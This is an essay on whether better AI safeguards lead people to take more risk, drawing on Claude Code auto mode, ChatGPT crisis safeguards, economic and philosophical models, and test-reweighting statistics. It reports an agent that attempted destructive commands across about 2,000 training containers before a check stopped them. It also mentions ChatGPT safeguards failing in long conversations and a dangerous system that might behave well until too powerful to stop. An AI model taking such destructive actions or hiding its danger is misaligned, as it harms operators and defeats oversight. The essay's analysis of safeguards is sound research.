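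Some users do give the agent different work. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. with nobody approving its commands, and he said that only auto mode makes such work possible. But Zhou's team gives overnight agents research tasks with a clear score to improve, and the company blocks the most dangerous commands outright, so the work may be longer without being more dangerous.

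Other customers keep their riskiest work away from the check. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) and verifies each step by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou also switches modes when the agent reviews a colleague's code. The students who wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others had the same preference. These examples come from a few satisfied customers in a company's own article, so they show that the shift can go in either direction but not which direction is more common.

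Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, before auto mode, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed, because the runs lengthened steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out.

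Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between instructions) compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have kept a backup by supervising the agent's work instead of approving it in advance. An interruption can stop a bad line of work that no single command would reveal, but it is less useful against a command that does its damage in a second. The higher rate may also mean that experienced users had harder tasks, on which the agent needed more help. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

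Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records of Claude Code use with records of the resulting software changes, and it found almost no difference in the type of work between short and long runs. New features made up 22% to 25% of the changes and bug fixes 25% to 27%, whatever the length of the run. The longest runs did slightly more work on features and slightly less tidying of old code. People were active for less than a third of the time in 83% of the longest runs but in only 9% of short ones, partly because the same few minutes of typing are a smaller share of a longer run.

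This is close to a null result, and it counts against the idea that people save a special kind of work for unattended agents. But these types of work are too broad to measure risk, since a "new feature" can be a different colour for a button or a new way to log in to a bank. Among the longest runs that built features, about a tenth dealt with logins and access rights, where mistakes can be serious, but there is no matching figure for short runs.

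A more direct measure is to score the actions that agents take. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company noted that it could use the same method to monitor whether people move towards riskier and more autonomous uses. A rise from 0.8% to 1.6% would double the number of irreversible actions, but more than 98% of actions would still be reversible, so people might not notice even a serious shift unless they measured it specifically.

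No one seems to have published such scores for people's tasks before and after they switched to auto mode. The evidence suggests that people give coding agents more unattended time and that some use it for larger jobs. It is unknown whether those jobs are also more dangerous, but more work could itself bring more dangerous commands. Anthropic found that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If dangerous commands rose in the same proportion, the increase would use up only a small part of the 7.8-fold margin.

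An incident inside Anthropic, where auto mode is also the default, gives a clearer idea of how severe a rare failure could be. During a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers (separate units of running software) and to make deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training AI models. The check flagged the commands before they ran. The breadth of an agent's access determines how much damage a missed command could do, though the incident doesn't show that anyone had given this agent such wide access because of the check.

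### Reviewing high-stakes changes oneself

Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its documentation lists manual mode as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. These warnings are narrower than the original advice to stay in isolated environments, which is one sign that a company can relax its own rules as a safeguard improves.

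If people follow the advice, the most dangerous cases will go to a person and the check will receive a less dangerous mix. In the experiment, the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands and the testers stopped 13.6%. Someone who switches to manual mode gives up the check, so their own review has to stop more than 89% to reduce the number that get through. The advice therefore protects only people who actually read the commands. An engineer who switches for twenty minutes because a live system is at stake will surely read more carefully than a tester in the middle of a long session, and may have information about the system that the check lacks.

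Users can keep auto mode on and add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before certain kinds of action. Such a rule applies in every mode. The check still handles the rest of the work, and users see only the few prompts they have decided are worth reading. Fewer prompts should also reduce the habit that seemed to develop after 50 of them, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this combination.

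Time, as well as habit, limits human review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, the agents that employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Employees have responded by building tools to see what the agents are doing. Anthropic uses AI far more than most companies, but any team that adds agents without adding people to read their output will face the same problem, even if everyone is as careful as before.

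People may also accept an agent's judgement after reading it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. The figure also doesn't measure how often experts would accept a harmful suggestion. The result still suggests that a person who reviews a plan may end up confirming it, even though Claude Code users reject 39% of plans.

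Researchers have similar concerns about assistants that protect people's privacy. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) found that participants liked the idea of an agent that watches over all their accounts and saves them effort. It warns that these features could lead people to stop watching for themselves and delegate too much. This prediction is based on how participants talked about such agents, since the study didn't measure how people used one.

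### Long conversations with a chatbot

A programmer can undo many of an agent's mistakes, but the harm may be impossible to undo when a chatbot fails someone in a suicidal crisis. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people to crisis lines. Separate software also blocks some unsafe answers.

In August 2025, after several cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. The blocking software also sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

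Because of this weakness, a safeguard's hardest conversations could be with the people who trust the chatbot most. Someone who tries a chatbot once and finds it unhelpful has a short conversation, where the safeguards worked best, but someone who comes to confide in it may talk for hours or return every night. As trust grew, the cases could therefore get harder even if the number of people in crisis stayed the same.

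The human backup may weaken at the same time. For someone in crisis, that backup is a friend, relative, doctor or hotline worker, and ChatGPT's referrals are meant to bring such people in. They can't see the conversation unless the person shows it to them, so if the person talks to the chatbot instead of to them, they can't notice a bad answer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many users show signs of these problems in a given week:

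| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small shares amount to many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the numbers at about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, out of 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The estimates are uncertain because software used to detect something this rare will flag many conversations by mistake.

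The third row comes closest to a measure of lost backup, because OpenAI's definition of unhealthy attachment includes signs of attachment to the model at the expense of relationships with other people. But the figure doesn't show how many of those people had someone to talk to before they started using ChatGPT.

### What has changed since 2025

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. As with the Swedish mammograms, software now sorts the cases, so if it misses the distress, the conversation stays with the ordinary model.

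By October, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on those subjects, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also built a harder test for long conversations, based on realistic situations in which the model was likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

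OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The remaining 9% of failures therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad answer each week. The standard for judging answers is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who judged them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

With the 65% reduction in the rate of poor answers, the number of conversations about suicide and self-harm would have to grow to about 2.9 times its previous level before there were as many poor answers as before. That is a much smaller increase than the one for auto mode, and an even smaller one would be enough if the conversations also became harder. Reaching that point wouldn't necessarily mean that people were worse off. Someone with nobody else to talk to may benefit from a chatbot that usually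 responds well, though someone who would otherwise have called a friend or a hotline may be worse off.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that a model now also writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. A question that looks harmless on its own may look worrying if the same person talked about suicide the day before. The 2025 safeguards were poor at making this connection because the earlier signs could be far back in a long conversation or in a different one.

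In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long conversations increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harming others. When the signs were spread across several conversations, the increases were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harming others. These are relative gains reported without the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. They are good evidence that OpenAI has reduced the problem it described in 2025, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT still fails in real conversations that last for weeks.

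### Trust in the safeguard or in the chatbot?

These figures don't show why people bring a crisis to ChatGPT. Some might do so because they believe it will recognise an emergency and get them help, which would be reliance on the safeguard. Others may like the way it talks, or find it easier than telling a person. Many may use it simply because it is free and available in the middle of the night, when therapists aren't.

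People seem more likely to trust the chatbot than its safeguards. Much of the protection is invisible until it acts, and someone who starts by asking for help with an essay and ends up talking about despair probably hasn't thought about it. But after several kind and sensible answers, they may conclude that the chatbot is safe to confide in, without knowing that safety training helped produce those answers.

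People may bring the same conversations to the chatbot out of either kind of trust, but each kind needs a different response. If people come because they have heard about the crisis features, OpenAI could explain more clearly where those features fail. If they come because the chatbot feels like a friend, a warning about its safeguards may do little, and people could bring more crises to a warmer model even if its safeguards haven't changed. OpenAI already addresses trust in the chatbot by training ChatGPT to encourage people who prefer it to human company to keep up their other relationships.

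People around the user seem more likely than the user to rely on the safeguard itself. In August 2025, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls. A parent who would once have kept a teenager off ChatGPT, or asked what they talked about, may now allow it or stop asking. The safeguard could then have more conversations to handle, with less parental oversight behind it, even if the teenager's own trust hasn't changed.

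If the share of users in crisis later rose, the cause would also be unclear. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change as its definitions and methods improve and as its users' behavior changes. More people may be struggling, the software may have become better at detecting them, or people who used to tell nobody may have started telling a chatbot.

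## Could a better safeguard leave people less safe?

Drivers' extra risk-taking seemed to cancel less than 4% of the benefit of collision warnings, and even Peltzman's disputed estimate was only that safety rules had saved no lives. In theory, though, people could take so much extra risk that a better safeguard leads to more harm. An economic model and a philosophical argument are meant to show when this could happen, with AI companies as their main example.

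### Trammell's model

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, imagines a developer deciding how far to push a new AI system. Let $C$ stand for how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, or "use" for short. Let $S$ stand for the safety work that other people have already done. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

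Without use, there is no risk of catastrophe. More use raises the risk, and more safety work lowers it at any level of use above zero.

The developer gets $C + k$ if all goes well and 0 after a catastrophe. The number $k$ is how much better the developer finds life without the system than life after the catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses $C$ to maximise

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

Per unit of $C$, more use increases the gain by a proportion $1/(C+k)$ and reduces the chance of getting it by a proportion $1/S$. The best level of use is where these are equal, at $C = S - k$. If $S$ is no bigger than $k$, the system is too dangerous to use at all.

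When $k$ is 0, use rises in step with safety work, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much work people do. When $k$ is positive, which Trammell considers more plausible, use rises faster than safety work, so more safety work increases the danger. Safety work reduces the danger only if $k$ is negative, meaning that the developer would rather have the catastrophe than live without AI.

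These extreme results assume that the developer always wants more use. Trammell then adds an upper limit, the level of use the developer would choose if safety were no concern. In an invented example, $k$ is 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4. Everything depends on the limit:

| Use the developer would want if safety were no concern | Actual use | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
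| 1 | 1 → 1 | 61% → 78% | None |
| 1.5 | 1 → 1.5 | 61% → 69% | Partial, about half |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | 61% → 61% | Full |
| 3 or more | 1 → 3 | 61% → 47% | More than full |

Safety work can also do harm at first and good later. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once people flew about as much as they wanted, further improvements mostly made flying safer. In the example with a limit of 1.5, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100% when $S$ is 1, because the developer doesn't use the system. It falls to 55% when $S$ is 2.5 and rises to 86% when $S$ is 10.

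The result also depends on the formula for $P$, which allows a developer with twice the safety work to have twice the use at the same risk, so safety work encourages more use. Some safeguards don't have this effect. For example, a check on a coding agent might make work on a test database much safer but do nothing for a live one, so it would give a programmer no reason to move to the live one. Trammell recommends looking for safety work of this kind, which helps most at moderate levels of use. He also expects people's responses to offset only part of the safety gain in most real cases, partly because they take time to respond, and the danger is lower until they do.

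### Who gains from the extra use

In the last row of the table, a catastrophe becomes more likely, yet the developer's expected gain rises from 1.2 to 1.9. If the developer had kept use at 1, the gain would have been about 1.6. The developer chose more use over more safety, and someone who drives faster with better brakes to get to work sooner may be making an equally sensible choice. A person who knows the risks can't end up worse off by their own standards, because they could have carried on as before.

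But people can misjudge the risks. Suppose a safeguard does nothing, but the developer believes it has doubled $S$ from 2 to 4. Use still rises to 3, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 22% and the developer's expected gain drops from 1.2 to 0.9. Trammell points out that misjudgement can also weaken compensation, because people who underrate an improvement respond to it less.

The case for extra use is also weaker when other people bear the harm. A bystander who gets nothing from the system but would suffer in the catastrophe is worse off, because their chance of escaping it falls from 61% to 47%. If bystanders dread the catastrophe as much as the developer does, they need about a sixth of the developer's benefit from use to be no worse off.

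According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One such third party is a person whose face someone else puts into a fake intimate image. In Trammell's model, a developer who escapes most of the harm has a lower $k$. If $k$ is 0 instead of 1, the developer starts with twice the use, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% instead of 61%. Doubling the safety work then doubles use again, which leaves bystanders exactly as exposed as before. If a rule kept use at its original level, bystanders would get the full benefit of the added safety work.

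### Were people holding back?

A reader replied to Trammell that none of this applies unless developers show "meaningful restraint". If they are already going as fast as they can, as in the first row of the table, a safeguard can't make them go faster, and its whole benefit remains. The reader doubted in 2024 that AI developers were holding back, and thought they might never do so. Trammell also guessed that there wasn't much restraint yet, but expected more once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

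The same condition helps answer another common objection, that if better safety generally made people less safe, most safety work in engineering and medicine would have done harm, which is hard to believe. The model predicts only a small offset for cars, because most drivers already drive roughly as far and as fast as they want to. It predicts a larger offset in motor racing, where drivers hold back only for fear of crashing and a little more speed can win the race.

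The reader also argued that much of safety researchers' work shows how dangerous a system is and doesn't make it safer. If developers hold back to different degrees, the one who sees the least danger will go ahead first, so a shared and accurate picture of the risk could prevent a disaster. Trammell agreed that this kind of work doesn't raise the same worry.

To find out whether a developer is holding back, we would need to know what it would do if safety didn't matter. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of companies adopting AI, defines the "security discount" as the gap between what a firm would deploy if cyber risk were irrelevant and what it can justify deploying. In the model, the gap widens as AI becomes more capable, and better governance leads the firm to deploy more. No one seems to have measured this gap at an AI developer. Good evidence would be a finished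 product that a company held back despite losing significant sales, along with internal plans showing when it would otherwise have launched. Even better evidence would be a launch soon after a safeguard passed its tests, with nothing else having changed.

There is more evidence of restraint now than in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had been due in October and had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. A dishonest model is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have delayed it even without safety concerns.

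The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the delay as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. If companies are waiting for that, a better safeguard would end the wait. That might be what everyone wants, but it is also the condition under which Trammell's model predicts a large offset.

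### The climber's premises

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) reach a bleaker conclusion in *AI Safety*, the paper about the climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she slips. They offer it as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept. It has four premises:

- AI is certain to fail badly at some point. As an example of a bad failure, the philosophers suggest an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
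- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument holds even if nobody responds to the safeguard. Suppose AI gets more powerful every year whatever happens, and a safeguard delays the first failure from 2030 to 2035. The failure will be worse even if no developer has sped up, so the reply about restraint doesn't rebut the climber argument.

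The argument depends mostly on failure being certain. Suppose that without a safeguard, AI is sure to fail and do 10 units of harm, while with one, a failure would come later and do 50. If failure is certain either way, the safeguard makes the harm five times greater. But if the safeguard gives a 90% chance that the failure never happens, expected harm falls from 10 to 5. The safeguard reduces expected harm whenever that chance is above 80%.

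The philosophers give three reasons to doubt people who hope for this, whom they call optimists. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmers who write the safety code and the switch that cuts the power. Each step toward near-perfect safety is also harder than the last because it takes more precision, whereas doing damage takes none. Even if AI's power to protect generally keeps pace with its power to harm, one may briefly get ahead of the other, and the later that happens, the worse the result.

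These are good reasons to think that the risk will never reach zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. A 1% chance of failure every year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2%. The philosophers' point about fallible people implies that the risk can't keep halving, which is probably right. The whole argument depends on how low the annual risk can get and how long people will keep taking it, and both are open questions.

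With a safety net, more power need not mean more damage, since a climber with a net can fall from higher up and be fine. The philosophers reply that containing a disaster faces the same obstacles as preventing one, and that some damage, such as deaths, is irreversible. Containment could also make the timing of failures less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, but one that is equally likely in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. This is a problem only if the measure doesn't also reduce the damage much. If it halved the damage, the average would be 20.5, below the original 25. The philosophers accept that some measures, like handles on a cliff that both prevent falls and break them, could be good overall.

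The argument also covers only the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack to succeed will be 15 times as large, but you will still have saved 2,000 lives. The philosophers agree about this case, but say that AI disasters aren't set in advance as these attacks are. An early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and so bring the worst disaster sooner. Both effects are possible, but the argument's premises don't imply either of them.

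Whether a safety measure makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails depends on the measure. Commenters on an online post of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne objected that it overlooks pausing AI development, a safety measure that stops AI from becoming more powerful. Another commenter, who found the argument excellent, said developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising way to make AI safe. If so, they would make AI more powerful with or without safety work, though that work could still delay the first failure.

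That leaves the principle that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The philosophers mention promises as a possible exception, but think using them to escape the argument would be desperate. A duty to people in danger now is a more serious exception. An engineer who left a deadly fault in place, hoping to avoid a worse accident years later, would be sacrificing identifiable people on the basis of a guess.

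Sterri and Skjelbred raise this problem in *Automation and Its Discontents*, the closest published reply. They are answering a related argument by Simon Goldstein and two of the three philosophers, that preventing small AI accidents may remove the warnings that could lead to a ban on dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that making serious accidents more likely is permissible for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that it would work. People may dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a large one may come too late, and a truly dangerous system may behave well until it is too powerful to stop.

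Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens. This advice is much milder than refusing the climber her chalk, and people can follow it while building good safeguards.

### OpenAI's plan to relax its restrictions

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and had new tools. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that ChatGPT would get more personality, fulfil requests it used to block and eventually write erotica for verified adults.

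Altman had a reasonable case for relaxing the restrictions. In the post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* (2025), he said they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. After a backlash, he added that OpenAI would treat users in a crisis very differently from others and did not plan to change its strict mental health policies, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). If new tools can tell who is in danger, it makes sense to stop restricting everyone else. OpenAI's own estimate that an update had cut the rate of poor answers by 65% gives this some support. But the argument depends on the tools recognising a crisis, and they were new. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health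 issues*, points out that the company was only about a month into a 120-day plan for better protections.

The tools weren't the only possible reason for the change. Axios notes that the change could help OpenAI sign up paying subscribers. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that rivals including Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman also defended the decision on principle. Any of these reasons could have led to the same announcement without the new tools.

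By September 2026, after repeated delays, OpenAI had no launch date for adult content, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The plan depended on reliable checks of users' ages. OpenAI had cited one safeguard as a reason to relax its limits, but nearly a year later it had not done so, at least for erotica.

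### Anthropic's release of a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic released a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, because its skill at finding security weaknesses made it dangerous. Anthropic said then that it hoped to make such capabilities widely available once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, it judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. A second version, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners.

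This is better evidence of a link than Altman's post, because Anthropic named the condition two months before it acted. But its terms were loose, and Anthropic itself decided when it had met the condition. The release also came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) reports. A security executive told SC Media that being first to market with such a model matters. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article that calls the split release reasonable, mentions that some observers saw the emphasis on danger as advertising for the technology.

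Anthropic could cite tests, reported by SC Media, in which the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers didn't try to evade them, and over 1,000 hours of deliberate attacks succeeded only a handful of times. The company tuned the safeguards so cautiously that they sometimes block harmless requests. It also expected other companies to release similar models with fewer protections within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, withholding Fable 5 would have achieved only a limited delay, while defenders and everyone else went without its benefits.

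Even if no one is careless, a very good filter can lead to more harm when it is the reason for a wider release. In an invented example, a small group of trusted users makes 10 attempts at misuse in a year with no filter, and all 10 get through. After a public release with a filter that stops 99% of attempts, the public makes 10,000 attempts in a year, and 100 get through.

### How competition affects the decision

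A company may also respond to its rivals' safeguards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low they race forever, and when it is high they don't race. A safeguard that reduced the risk for both could therefore start a race that they had avoided out of fear. But competition can also make companies less cautious without any safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. If companies are already racing as fast as they can, a safeguard can't make them much less cautious.

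### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

A company that has decided to release a product will mention whatever makes it look safe, so we can't tell from the announcement whether it would have released the product on the same day without the safeguard. We also hear more about safeguards that accompany a launch than about those that failed to change anyone's mind. Decisions that go against a company's commercial interest are more informative. OpenAI's cancelled launch is good evidence that failing a test can stop a release, and so some evidence that passing one can permit it.

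Companies can also rely on a safety record that doesn't apply to the new use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing, under business pressure, added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Boeing's use of the tanker's record doesn't prove that the record caused its decision to add the subsystem.

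## What should a test before release include?

Boeing relied on a record from a tanker aircraft that didn't apply to its airliner. An average test score can mislead similarly, because it depends on the cases in the test as well as on the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the software's accuracy there would be 90.7%.

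### Reweighting the score

Testers can avoid this problem by reporting a catch rate for each kind of hazard. Anyone can then average those rates using the mix they expect in real use, which statisticians call reweighting:

$$\text{overall catch rate} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of hazards that are of kind $k$, and $c_k$ is the catch rate for that kind.

The invented safeguard from the worked example catches 99% of easy hazards and 70% of hard ones. In a test where 95% of the hazards are easy, it catches 97.55% of them overall. If people's trust in it later raises the share of hard hazards to a quarter, it catches 91.75%. The share it misses more than triples, from 2.45% to 8.25%.

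Separate rates also let a company work out how large a share of hard hazards it can tolerate. Each extra percentage point of hard hazards lowers this safeguard's score by 0.29 points. If the company needs a score of at least 95%, the safeguard falls short once hard hazards make up more than about 14% of all hazards. The company would also need the other parts of the harm formula to predict harm.

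### Testing enough hard cases

A test that copies today's mix of cases contains few of the hard ones that trust may bring. If 5% of 1,000 test hazards are hard, the test has only 50 hard hazards. If the safeguard catches 35 of them, its estimated catch rate on hard hazards is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. In a mix where a quarter of the hazards are hard, the overall catch rate could then range from about 88% to 94%.

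Testers can get much more precise estimates from the same 1,000 hazards by making half of them hard. The interval for hard hazards narrows to 66–74%, and the estimate for easy ones stays precise. The margin of error for the harder mix falls from about 3.2 percentage points to 1.2. The raw score on this test would be only 84.5%, so testers have to reweight it before using it as a forecast.

Small groups cause the same difficulty in medicine. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested ways to make models more accurate for the patients they serve worst. None consistently helped, but the estimates were imprecise because some groups were small and had few of the events being predicted.

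Having too few hard cases in a test can be an even bigger problem when a system passes every one. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) studies this for the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In its example, a system responds correctly to 3,000 test emergencies. If the tests match the mix of emergencies in real use, this gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 emergencies.

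But only six of the 3,000 tests covered one rare kind of emergency. A system that failed in 39% of such emergencies would pass all six tests about one time in 20, so the tests can't rule out a failure rate that high. If this kind grew from 0.2% to 10.2% of all emergencies, the upper limit on the overall failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 4%.

The remedy requires fairly few extra tests. If a kind's share might grow by $\Delta p$, Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding $N\,\Delta p$ tests of that kind, where $N$ is the original number of tests. For a possible rise of 10 percentage points, that means 300 extra tests. The upper limit could then rise at most about 2.3-fold, and only if a different lightly tested kind grew instead. Adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds would keep the original limit whichever kind grew by 10 points. The calculation works only for a system that passes every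 test, so it doesn't suit a safeguard that misses 30% of hard hazards.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the catch rate for each kind of case stays the same when the mix changes. That may not be true if a kind is too broad. Wiesbrock recommends dividing cases more finely until the failure rate is likely to be equal within each kind, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. In Wiesbrock's experiments, even a rough model of the mix did better than a standard method that ignores how common each case is.

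A medical test's accuracy can vary between groups of patients, which is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test. It would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or not pregnant at all, than in the wider community, where some are in the first days of pregnancy. The paper also describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that catches 97% of infections in a study of hospital patients but only 72% in the general population. Reweighting the hospital result by the number of infections wouldn't predict this drop, because infections in the general population are harder to detect.

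The effect is common but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, a test's accuracy varied significantly with how common the disease was. A safeguard may catch fewer than 70% of the hard cases if people hand over subtler ones, or more if people become careless in obvious ways. Testers can check for this by splitting the hard cases further, for instance by the speed of an approaching car, and seeing whether the catch rate varies.

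Reweighting also can't account for kinds of hazard that were missing from the test. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but 61% accurate in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia results could predict any part of the drop that came from Maryland having more of the types of people the model already found difficult. It couldn't predict the effect of similar people having different job prospects in Maryland, or of types of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

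Cai and colleagues' method estimates how much each of these causes contributes, but it needs some cases from the new setting with known outcomes. Before release, a team has such cases only if it has run a pilot or an earlier version of the product.

People can also leave out a kind of hazard because they never thought of it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this becomes more likely when engineers start from a list of hazards that an AI drafted. For a robot that cares for older people, the AI might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit hazards specific to people with dementia who live at home. Engineers may then spend most of their time checking the list instead of looking for what it lacks. The argument is theoretical, and Siddique estimated the size of the effect without measuring it. Still, it takes little effort for engineers to write their own list first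 and then ask an AI what they missed.

### Reporting the worst plausible mix

Nobody knows before release exactly what mix trust will bring, so a test report can include the result for the worst mix that seems plausible. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give a precise way to do this. They consider every group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and report the average loss in the worst one:

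$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,[\mu(Z)]$$

$Z$ is the features that define a kind of case, $\mu(Z)$ is the average loss on cases with those features, and $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the set of groups that are large enough. In effect, this lets any kind of case become up to $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in the test.

For the invented safeguard, suppose 5% of the test hazards are hard and $\alpha$ is 20%. The worst fifth of the test then contains all the hard hazards and three times as many easy ones, so its catch rate is 91.75%. If $\alpha$ is 5% instead, the worst group contains only hard hazards and its catch rate is 70%.

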